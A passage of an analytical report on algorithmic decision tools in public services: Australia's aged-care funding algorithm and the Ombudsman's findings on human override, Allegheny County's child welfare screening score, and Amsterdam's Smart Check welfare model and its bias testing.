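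Anderson's 104-page report, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The law gave assessors no way to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how answers determined funding. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that officials had not understood important parts of the law they had drafted, and perhaps still did not. The internal emails from October 2025 make that criticism easier to believe.

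Anderson also found that there had been no meaningful consultation on the current model, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. He found that the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, although the government's public statements gave the impression that they had concerned the current tool and rules.

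The report also criticises the supervision of assessors. The department had not enforced the quality controls in the assessment organisations' contracts or checked whether every assessor held the required clinical qualifications. Because the department was responsible for making sure assessors were competent, these failures undermine its habit of blaming them for bad inputs.

Anderson found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry, one on reviewing and explaining automated decisions and another proposing a body to audit them. He said the IAT would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A department official had written in October 2025 that it was "not a black box model", because independent experts could examine it if the department let them. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the equations are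 simple enough to inspect, but outsiders could not inspect them until the department published information about the calculation on 6 October 2026. Anderson said it was still unclear whether experts could use that information to reproduce people's results.

Anderson's investigation did not test whether the algorithm gives clinically correct results or how often it goes wrong. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports one complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. Such cases show that serious failures can happen, but not how often. Anderson's evidence about the law, the consultations and the supervision of assessors is much stronger than the available evidence about the algorithm's accuracy.

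He made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also wanted clearer explanations of how to seek review, stronger audits, and a comprehensive review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm. The department only "noted" the recommendation on overrides and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. Rae and Mark Butler, the health minister, said they would consider the report carefully. They acknowledged that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right" and said an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms would report in the first half of 2027.

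### What the internal reviews show

Anyone unhappy with their funding level has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department for an internal review. By the Senate hearing in early 2026, the department had registered about 800 requests and finalised 181, changing the decision in 24 of those. Aged Care Guide has later figures, from around mid-2026, on how the other cases ended.

| | Early 2026 | Around mid-2026 |
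|---|---|---|
| Reviews closed | 181 | 541 |
| Withdrawn | – | 215 |
| No legal standing | – | 102 |
| Original decision affirmed | – | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 24 | 132 |
| Share of all closed reviews that changed the decision | 13% | 24% |

The 24 per cent is misleading as a measure of how often a complaint was justified, because it counts withdrawn and invalid requests as if the department had upheld the original decision. It actually decided 224 cases, and it changed

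132 ÷ (92 + 132) ≈ 59 per cent

of them. The early figure may have the same flaw, since the officials' total of 181 "finalised" reviews did not separate decided cases from withdrawn ones. The rise from 13 to 24 per cent therefore does not prove that decisions got worse. The department may have closed the withdrawn and invalid requests first, or it may have become readier to change its mind.

The 59 per cent figure also cannot be taken as the share of all funding levels that are wrong. Perhaps one person in a hundred had asked for a review by early 2026, assuming assessments continued at the previous year's rate of more than 200,000, and people with a strong case are more likely to ask. Others with a strong case may never have asked. The Conversation's article says people often don't know the reasoning behind their score, and appeals can be cumbersome and stressful. Some of the 215 people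 who withdrew may have accepted the explanation, and others may have been too ill to go on.

The rules prescribe the criteria for each level, and these may bind the department's reviewers as strictly as they bind the delegates. If so, a review can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but cannot reject the algorithm's result when the answers are right. People whose needs the questions don't cover would then gain nothing from asking for a review. Many of the 132 changes could also be corrections of assessors' mistakes, which would be strong evidence of poor assessments but reveal little about the algorithm.

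### Safeguards added after the launch

The department could also correct errors at a delegate's request within 42 days of the decision. The launch instructions did not let anyone adjust a level for hardship or other unusual circumstances. When asked whether the algorithm took such circumstances into account, officials were to explain the three layers and say that similar people should receive similar funding.

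In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (April 2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill in the Senate. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would let assessors vary a result they consider inaccurate in their clinical judgement. It would also require notices to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and allow anyone assessed since November 2025 to ask for a reassessment.

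The government preferred to keep the power to override results inside the department. In July 2026 it announced a way for assessors to refer results they believed were wrong. Anderson doubted this was enough. On 16 October the government announced a stronger review of certain decisions, and it expects a route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. These arrangements protect consistency better than an open override, because one central team can apply the same standard everywhere. But an assessor who has seen that a woman can't get out of bed without help still has to persuade someone who hasn't met her, and the woman has to wait for the decision.

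A remedy that takes months will come too late for some applicants. More than 6,400 people died while waiting for Support at Home funding, according to data that Head Topics cites. That figure does not measure harm from the algorithm, since some would have died whatever level they received, and long waits existed before the launch.

In November 2026 a Senate committee published an interim report on Support at Home with 19 recommendations. It urged the government to change the law immediately so that clinicians can override the algorithms at the point of assessment, because senators argued that the tools often underestimate what people need. Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* reports that the committee was also concerned about the priority mechanism for people with complex needs, which officials said they were reviewing. Rae defended the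 government's record by pointing out that it had doubled the aged care budget to A$44 billion. According to the Change.org petition, the Senate has already passed an override bill and the government is blocking it.

### Would overrides bring back unequal treatment?

Pugh's worry about discretion is reasonable. Most of the bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode their algorithm, and aged care assessors might do the same, or might help people in some places more than in others. But nobody needs to guess, because the department probably has much of the evidence already. Assessors could still change results in 2024–25. The department could run the current algorithm on the answers from that year and compare its levels with those the assessors approved, after translating the old four-level scale into the new one. For two regions, A and B, the comparison would be

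regional gap = average (approved level − algorithm's level) in A − average (approved level − algorithm's level) in B.

A gap near zero would mean that, on average, assessors in the two regions departed from the algorithm to a similar extent. The department should repeat the comparison for individual assessors, for First Nations people and for people who speak little English, because a fair regional average can hide unfair treatment within a region.

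A large gap would still not prove unequal treatment, since assessors in region A may have met more people whose needs the algorithm missed. Testing this would require clinicians to reassess a random sample without knowing the original results. Suppose they assess 1,000 people in each region and find that the algorithm placed 150 too low in each. These figures and those below are invented.

| | Region A | Region B |
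|---|---|---|
| Placed too low by the algorithm | 150 | 150 |
| Correctly raised by assessors | 120 | 40 |
| Wrongly raised by assessors | 30 | 30 |
| Still too low after overrides | 30 | 110 |

Without overrides, 150 people in each region receive too little. With overrides, such a person has an 80 per cent chance of a correction in A but only 27 per cent in B. Treatment is less equal, but 160 people now get what they need, and the number at the wrong level falls from 300 to 200. A government that looked only at the gap between the regions would reject overrides.

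It would have a better reason to hesitate if the budget were fixed. The assessors in the example raised 220 people to a higher level. If each costs an extra A$10,000 a year, that comes to A$2.2 million, or about 205 level 1 packages. Under a fixed budget, the overrides, including the 60 that were wrong, would make people in the queue wait longer. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level on 30 June 2026. If the shortage is of providers rather than money, as Rae suggested, the extra funding may go unspent. Any test of the override should therefore record waiting times and the care people actually receive.

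The government could get stronger evidence by restoring the override in stages, starting with randomly chosen assessment organisations. In organisations with and without the override, pairs of assessors would independently assess the same people, so researchers could measure how often they agreed on a level. Researchers would also track falls, hospital stays and moves into nursing homes to learn whether people whose level an assessor raised had needed the extra care. The department's *Single Assessment System (SAS) quarterly needs assessment data report* (2026) already covers the volume and speed of assessments, and it could add the number of overrides by region and assessors' reasons for them.

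Researchers should also look at the questionnaire answers. An assessor who thinks a level is too low but can't change it may be tempted to go back and make the person seem frailer than they are. If answers since November 2025 cluster just above the point where funding rises, and earlier answers do not, some assessors are probably still using discretion. They would be doing so without giving reasons, and the department would have no record of whom they had helped.

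## Allegheny County's child welfare score: consultation during design

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) when they take reports of neglect. The tool gives each report a score, which helps staff decide whether to investigate the family. Staff can override the tool, unlike aged care assessors in Australia, who helped to test a tool before the government removed their power to override it. The county held meetings about the AFST while researchers were designing it, commissioned an ethical review and began using it in August 2016.

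The county believed that staff were overlooking children in danger, because four in five of the children who died or nearly died from abuse had been reported but not investigated (Culhane, *Using Predictive Modeling to Improve Child Welfare Decision Making*, 2017). That figure alone does not show that staff could have chosen better, because they also receive thousands of reports about children who come to no serious harm. The designers' study of past cases, described in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), is better evidence. Staff had declined to investigate one in four of the children the model would have flagged, but had investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk cases. Only 1 per cent of these led to foster care within two years.

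### From a phone call to a score

If a teacher, relative or neighbour calls the county's hotline to allege physical or sexual abuse, the county investigates without using the score. The tool covers neglect, from poor hygiene to inadequate housing, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. For neglect reports, a call screener questions the caller, searches the county's records and recommends whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). The screener runs the tool only after making this recommendation. A supervisor then sees the score and makes the final decision. This order, with a human judgment before the score, improved results in the experiments Green cites.

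The first version of the tool, used until late 2018, contained two statistical models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Each model weighed more than 100 factors and converted the result into a score from 1 to 20, with about a twentieth of past cases at each level. Staff saw one number for the whole report:

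score shown = highest score from either model for any child in the report.

This rule makes large families more likely to get high scores. A single child has a 15 per cent chance of a foster care score of 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of four children scored that high would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48 per cent. Siblings share many family records, so the real difference is smaller.

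A report with a foster care score of 18 or more received the label "mandatory screen-in." Despite the name, a supervisor could decline to investigate after documenting the reasons. As with Medicaid renewals, the default matters here, because a labelled family was investigated unless someone justified leaving it alone.

The foster care model was moderately accurate. Given two investigated children, only one of whom later entered foster care, it gave that child the higher score about 70 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The county had originally published a higher figure, inflated by a technical mistake.

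Foster care is also an imperfect measure of abuse, and critics say the tool only predicts what the child welfare system will do. The county replies that a judge decides on foster care after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. The judge's review helps, but it covers only families the county has already brought to court. The designers also compared the scores with hospital records. Of the children with the top foster care score, 0.65 per cent had gone to hospital after harming themselves, compared with 0.03 per cent of those with the lowest score. The score therefore seems to track some real suffering, although self-harm does not prove neglect.

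### Why public services leave more data

The county's data come from 21 sources, including jail bookings, earlier child welfare reports and publicly funded treatment for mental illness and addiction. Suppose two mothers seek help for depression. One goes to a publicly funded clinic and the other pays a private therapist, so the county has a record of only the first. If the model has learned that such records often precede foster care, the first mother's children will score higher even though both mothers have the same illness. The second mother's children may score too low, so the county can also miss a child in danger because of the uneven data.

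The county disputes part of this criticism. It calculated that receiving public benefits such as food stamps lowered the score for 45 per cent of families, compared with the scores of similar families who did not receive them. But this means benefits did not lower the score for the other 55 per cent, and the calculation does not cover other records that poorer families are more likely to have.

The tool does not use race, because adding it did not make the score more accurate. The county acknowledges that other factors, such as criminal records, correlate with race and may reflect institutional bias.

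### The racial gap with and without workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the decisions county staff made between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They assumed the tool would investigate every report with a score of at least 15, which it labels high risk, and they left out reports on which staff had no choice. With the tool deciding alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Staff using the tool reduced this gap to 9 points.

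In April 2022, shortly before the paper was presented, the county told the researchers that some of their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with the corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

| Share of children investigated | Original data: Black | Original data: white | Gap | Corrected data: Black | Corrected data: white | Gap |
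|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main result held on the corrected data, but the first row changes how to interpret it. The gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 points afterwards. Staff mostly prevented the tool from making their decisions less equal, rather than using it to make them much more equal than before.

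Some of the difference between the two gaps may also come from the number of investigations. On the corrected data, following the tool alone would have meant investigating about 59 per cent of these children, whereas staff investigated about 47 per cent. However, in the original data the staff's gap was smaller at every threshold Cheng and colleagues tried, so the finding probably does not depend on the choice of 15 as the threshold.

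A gap between groups can be fair, because children in one group may be in danger more often. But an investigation is a burden even when it finds nothing, as it was for the claimants the Dutch and British systems selected. On the corrected figures, full automation would have meant about 3,000 more investigations of Black children in under two years, counting a child once for each report.

Nobody can yet say whether staff or the tool judged risk more accurately. In the original data, the tool's decisions matched later events for 51.0 per cent of children and the staff's for 46.5 per cent. The correction reversed the order, with 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for staff. The measure is also weak, because an investigation can change what happens next. If staff did not investigate a child's case, nobody knows whether an investigation would have led to foster care.

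### Why staff disagreed with the score

Cheng and colleagues watched 13 call screeners and supervisors at work in July 2021 and interviewed them. Staff said the score did not properly account for the allegation itself. One screener wanted to investigate a report with a middling score of 11 because it combined alleged drug use, young children, missed school and bad teeth, though any one or two of these would not have been enough. Another report, about a family with many earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public mental health services, had the maximum score of 20. The screener saw no point in investigating because the child was already in custody.

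Six screeners and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services, and too low if they had little. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one worker who ignored a parent's old conviction because it had "nothing to do with what's going on today". Because Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, disregarding such records would narrow the racial gap even if workers never thought about race.

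Some screeners considered race. Five said people report Black families too readily, and one described a white teenager who needed nine root canals but whose dentist had not reported his parents. Others said they never considered race. One supervisor called the smaller racial gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

These explanations are plausible but unproven. Staff offered them three years after the decisions in the data, when they were already using a second version of the tool. Staff also discussed difficult cases with colleagues across the office, which may have corrected some individual prejudices, but the study could not measure how much.

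### When the scores were wrong

A programming fault let researchers test whether staff noticed wrong scores. For roughly the first year and a half, some database searches wrongly returned zero, so the scores left out parts of some families' histories. Most scores were still right or nearly right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores staff saw with the correct ones, which the researchers calculated later.

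Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, as more than half of the underestimated families they investigated later received services, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. Even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low, staff investigated the highest-risk children about as often as when it was right.

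Staff were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They were clearly less likely to investigate overestimated families only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that carried the mandatory label, and still investigated 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. Human review therefore did more to catch missed dangers than to spare families unnecessary investigations.

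Staff could do this because they still heard the call and could open the records the tool had misread. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* raises the question of whether new employees, who have always worked with a score, would do as well.

### The county's evaluations and later studies

The county commissioned two outside evaluations of the tool, and charitable funders paid for them. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) examined the tool's effect on decisions. Cheng and colleagues summarise the results as mixed. Staff became more accurate at choosing which children to investigate, but perhaps slightly less accurate at choosing which to leave alone. They did not investigate fewer children overall. The racial gap in investigations shrank, but the racial gap in accuracy may have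 grown. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* concludes more cautiously that the tool neither clearly reduced nor clearly increased racial disparities.

All of these studies compare periods before and after the launch, so other changes in those years, including changes the county made to its procedures when it introduced the tool, may have affected the results. *Better Together?* (2025) avoids this problem with a field experiment that made a similar child protection score available for a random selection of families. Access to the score reduced harm to children, narrowed racial disparities, and shifted workers' discussions towards matters that complemented the score. This is the strongest evidence in favour of such tools, but it supports using a score to inform people, not to replace them.

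The AI Incident Database's *Incident 502* summarises an ACLU analysis, which found that the Allegheny tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. If the tool counts a parent's use of disability or mental health services as a risk, staff have to correct the scores one family at a time.

### Who took part, and when

In 2014 the county invited proposals for "decision-support tools and predictive analytics" and received 15. It chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand. Because the county had already asked for predictive tools, the later meetings could influence how it used such a tool but not whether it sought one.

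The county held six meetings specifically about the project. At three early meetings, it collected comments from funders and "key external stakeholders". It then invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU, to three open meetings about progress and the timetable. The county says this feedback influenced the project throughout, but its list of questions and answers gives no example of a resulting change.

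Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), the second outside evaluation, lists interviews with 23 staff members just before the launch. Four months after the launch, the evaluators interviewed more staff, along with service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The report lists no interviews with parents under investigation. The interviewees who were not staff mostly praised the county's openness.

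Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined eight official documents about the tool and found no affected families among the participants. They argue that professionals stood in for the community, which they see as part of a wider pattern in how agencies record consultation. However, Hornby Zeller Associates mention "consumer groups" at the county's presentations, whose members may have included parents who had used the county's services. Any parents there would still have had little power. Nobody who attended could stop the project, so the meetings rank as informing or consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

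### What staff and families asked for

Call screeners complained that the tool was slow and sometimes timed out, and one wanted the score to be easier to see. In a survey some months after the launch, only half were confident that the score assessed risk accurately, and 72 per cent said it occasionally seemed wrong. They worried most that it could not take account of a family's present situation, such as help that was already working. All of them still said they felt adequately prepared to use the tool.

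Families outside the consultation raised deeper objections. Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops with affected families and workers for *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*. Two of its authors, Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had designed the Allegheny tool. According to Pandey and Saxena, families objected to treating poverty as a sign of bad parenting. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* adds that participants' general distrust of the child welfare system affected whether they found an algorithm acceptable. However, *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that families and workers in research with affected communities saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses.

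Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, went further and asked whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. They held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly parents who had dealt with the child welfare system and people who worked in it. Most participants opposed current predictive tools because they expected the tools to worsen existing problems. Participants suggested instead using data to evaluate agencies and their workers, to tell teachers and doctors when not to report a family, or to direct help to families before anything went wrong. Some preferred solutions with little or no technology.

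Neither study can represent the families of Allegheny County. Most of the participants in the 2022 workshops lived in New York or California, and 13 came through an organisation for affected parents, whose members may be more critical than others. The researchers also recruited few adults who had been in foster care, some of whom might have wanted the county to intervene sooner.

The contrast between staff and families is imperfect because many workshop participants were both child welfare workers and parents who had experienced an investigation. Another reason is that the county's evaluators asked screeners how well the tool worked, while the workshops asked people to imagine doing without it. Allegheny's screeners might also have questioned whether to use the tool at all if anyone had asked them.

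### Which requests became safeguards

| Concern | Who raised it | What the county did |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that look wrong | Call screeners | Added a way to report them |
| Present circumstances missing from the score | Call screeners | Kept the final decision with a supervisor |
| Collection of new data about families | People at community meetings | Said the tool used only data the county already had |
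| Continued openness | Community organisations | Published evaluations and methods |
| Use of welfare records | Families in workshops, outside critics | Removed public assistance data from the second version |
| Whether to predict risk at all | Families in workshops, outside critics | Kept the tool |

The table matches concerns with responses, but the concerns did not necessarily cause the responses. Supervisors made the final decision even before the tool existed. The county removed the public assistance data in late 2018, before Brown and colleagues published their study. Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) attributes the new version to the outside evaluation and a commitment to improvement.

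The second version also stopped predicting new reports and added a "low risk" label, which made not investigating the default for some families and better balanced the mandatory label. But it only partly addressed the objection about poverty, because public treatment records and criminal records can still identify poorer families. The workers who complained in 2021 that public services raised a family's score were already using this version.

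The most formal safeguard before launch was an ethical review by two academics, Tim Dare from Auckland and Eileen Gambrill from Berkeley. They approved the tool, mainly because it predicted better than the alternatives. Pandey and Saxena quote the reviewers' view that there are "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". This argument is serious because a worse prediction can leave a child in danger, but it applies only if the county should predict risk at all, which the families disputed. The county calls the review independent, although Dare had co-written a 2012 report with several of the tool's designers on predicting risk to children in New Zealand.

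### The county's defence and the tool in 2026

Erin Dalton, who runs the county's Department of Human Services, says nobody should have to make about 15,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". Staff could already search the records before the tool existed, but searching took time, and some screeners did it for fewer than half of all reports. Without a score, whether anyone noticed a family's history could depend on who answered the phone. The county also says it never meant the tool to replace staff. Critics fear that a future government could automate the decisions to save money, and the corrected figures show how that would probably affect the racial gap.

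At the end of October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still described the tool on its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, as supporting its call screeners, and added that the county had advised other places on similar tools. The page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the tool's second version predicted only whether the child would enter foster care. Unless the county has since changed what the tool predicts, a parent who reads the page could think that a high score measures danger at home, when it predicts a court's decision.

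## Amsterdam's Smart Check: objections before launch

Amsterdam asked welfare recipients about a risk model before using it on real applicants, and they told the city to stop. The city removed some of the data they objected to and went ahead. It ended the project twenty months later, in November 2023, after a live trial. In the trial, the model was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and it made more mistakes about some groups than others.

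Smart Check was a model that scored welfare applications. Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article. Smart Check would choose whom to investigate, and people would do the rest. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes one employee who checks each flag, another who investigates and a third who decides.

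Officials wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. They estimated that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the main aim was to prevent debts, since applicants who receive too much must pay it back. After the childcare benefits affair, officials also wanted to show that a city could use such a model without discriminating. They thought the model could be fairer than caseworkers because they could measure and correct its bias.

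### Building the model and defining fairness

Work began in 2019. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using a method called an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each fact contributes to a score. The model used 15 facts, including earlier welfare claims, assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

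Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in the training data. The model learned from staff's judgements about which cases had deserved investigation, and the city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective. The cases were also unusual, because more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

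The city then had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
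| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure, because more of the flags against them were wrong, but it treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the others. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

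That choice is reasonable, but it can hide a difference in risk between innocent people. The table implies that 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had reduced wrongful flags to 13.7 per cent of the non-Dutch group, matching the Dutch group, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34 per cent chance of a flag (13.7 ÷ 40.3), compared with 26 per cent for an innocent Dutch applicant. No correction can equalise both the share of all applicants wrongly flagged and the share of innocent applicants wrongly flagged unless the groups contain the same share of innocent people or the model wrongly flags no one.

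### Testing and reweighting

The city tried the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

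Unusually, the city checked its caseworkers in the same way. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the old cases, counting some more heavily than others during training. In an invented example, the data contain 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants, and investigators considered 400 of the Western cases and 600 of the non-Western cases worth investigating. The data scientists count each of those 400 cases as 1.25 cases and each of those 600 as 0.83. Among the remaining cases, they count each Western case as 0.83 and each non-Western case as 1.25. Each group now appears to contain 500 cases worth investigating and 500 that are not, so the model gains little from using facts that indirectly indicate nationality.

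The correction worked on the past data, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents, who already faced more wrongful flags than other people, were at a greater disadvantage after the correction.

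### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it. Lighthouse Reports does not say how many applications the model flagged, but caseworkers would have sent about 110 to investigators at their usual rate of 7 per cent. Investigations of the flagged applications were hardly more likely to find a real problem than investigations of those caseworkers had selected.

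The bias had also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children.

The city's own account, on the research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. According to it, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, and the test for bias was inconclusive. The journalists' version is easier to check, because they published their code and the totals behind their analysis. But privacy law kept them from seeing individual records, so they depended on city officials to run their tests and send back those totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures.

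The sources also disagree about how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports write that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports are right, any comparison between the model and caseworkers relies on earlier applicants, who may have differed from those in the pilot.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the gap between men and women, given the size of the pilot. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, about 22 per cent more. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would appear by chance in roughly one pilot in six. The city therefore could neither confirm nor rule out that the model discriminated against women.

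### Why the correction failed on new applicants

Reweighting changes how much each fact counts, so that a model's mistakes balance out between nationalities in one set of old cases. It doesn't give the model a general rule to treat nationalities equally, so the mistakes may no longer balance if the next applicants have a different mix of facts.

Suppose the model relies on whether applicants have had several addresses, which is more common among non-Dutch applicants, and whether they have received welfare before, which is more common among Dutch applicants. At first it relies mainly on addresses and wrongly flags 15 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 10 per cent of Dutch applicants. The data scientists give less weight to addresses and more to earlier welfare, until the model wrongly flags 12 per cent of each group. The following year, more Dutch people who have received welfare before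 apply. The same model is now biased against Dutch applicants, wrongly flagging 16 per cent of them but still 12 per cent of the others.

Something like this probably happened in Amsterdam, because the training cases were so unlike ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports thinks this difference explains why the model flagged too many applicants, since a threshold suited to data full of suspicious cases is too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance.

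Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, warned about another limit of reweighting. A model that treats migrants fairly on average may still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain districts. Bias is also harder to detect in these smaller groups. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says one can really establish discrimination only after it has occurred. She would rather address its causes than adjust the model afterwards.

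### The Participation Council

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. It advised the city on work and welfare, whether or not the city asked, but had no veto. Officials first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after work on the system began.

The members were still unconvinced after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they formally advised the city to end the experiment. They objected that using some of the data, such as year of birth, would be discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control. They also called the use of personal data disproportionate, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

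That percentage is consistent with the city's figures, since caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent of people and fewer than half of the investigations found anything. It weakens the case for scoring everybody, but not by as much as the Council suggested, because caseworkers already read every application and the model also looked for honest mistakes that could lead to debts.

The city removed year of birth and other variables that might discriminate, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. These were real changes, but as in Allegheny County, they did not address whether to use such a model at all. The Council's participation never rose above tokenism on Arnstein's ladder, and it stopped taking part after about six months.

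Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the Council would ever have approved the model. He thinks there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agrees that they distrusted the model from the start, but says they wanted to know whether it would help or harm them. By the time of the pilot, the city had evidence of bias in the first version, which supported their fears.

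Elected politicians had even less chance to intervene. The city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had originally planned for the pilot.

### What ended the project

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the project could not meet the condition that it prevent unintended discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024 not to extend or develop it further.

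The Participation Council's opposition did not stop Smart Check. The city knew about the opposition for a year before the pilot but went ahead, and would probably have continued if the results had been good. The Council's measurable effect was on the choice of data.

But the pilot results alone did not settle the matter. De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, and a higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. Early in November, de Zwart had advised the city to stop because it had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of unequal treatment. Groot Wassink later said other parties would rightly have criticised him for a pilot with enormous bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions mounting political pressure. The Council may have contributed to that pressure, but nobody can measure how much.

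The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. If it had followed the Council's advice in March 2022, it would have saved some of that money and spared the applicants whom the model wrongly flagged in the pilot. But it would not have learned the results of the first bias test, which ran two months later.

### Back to caseworkers

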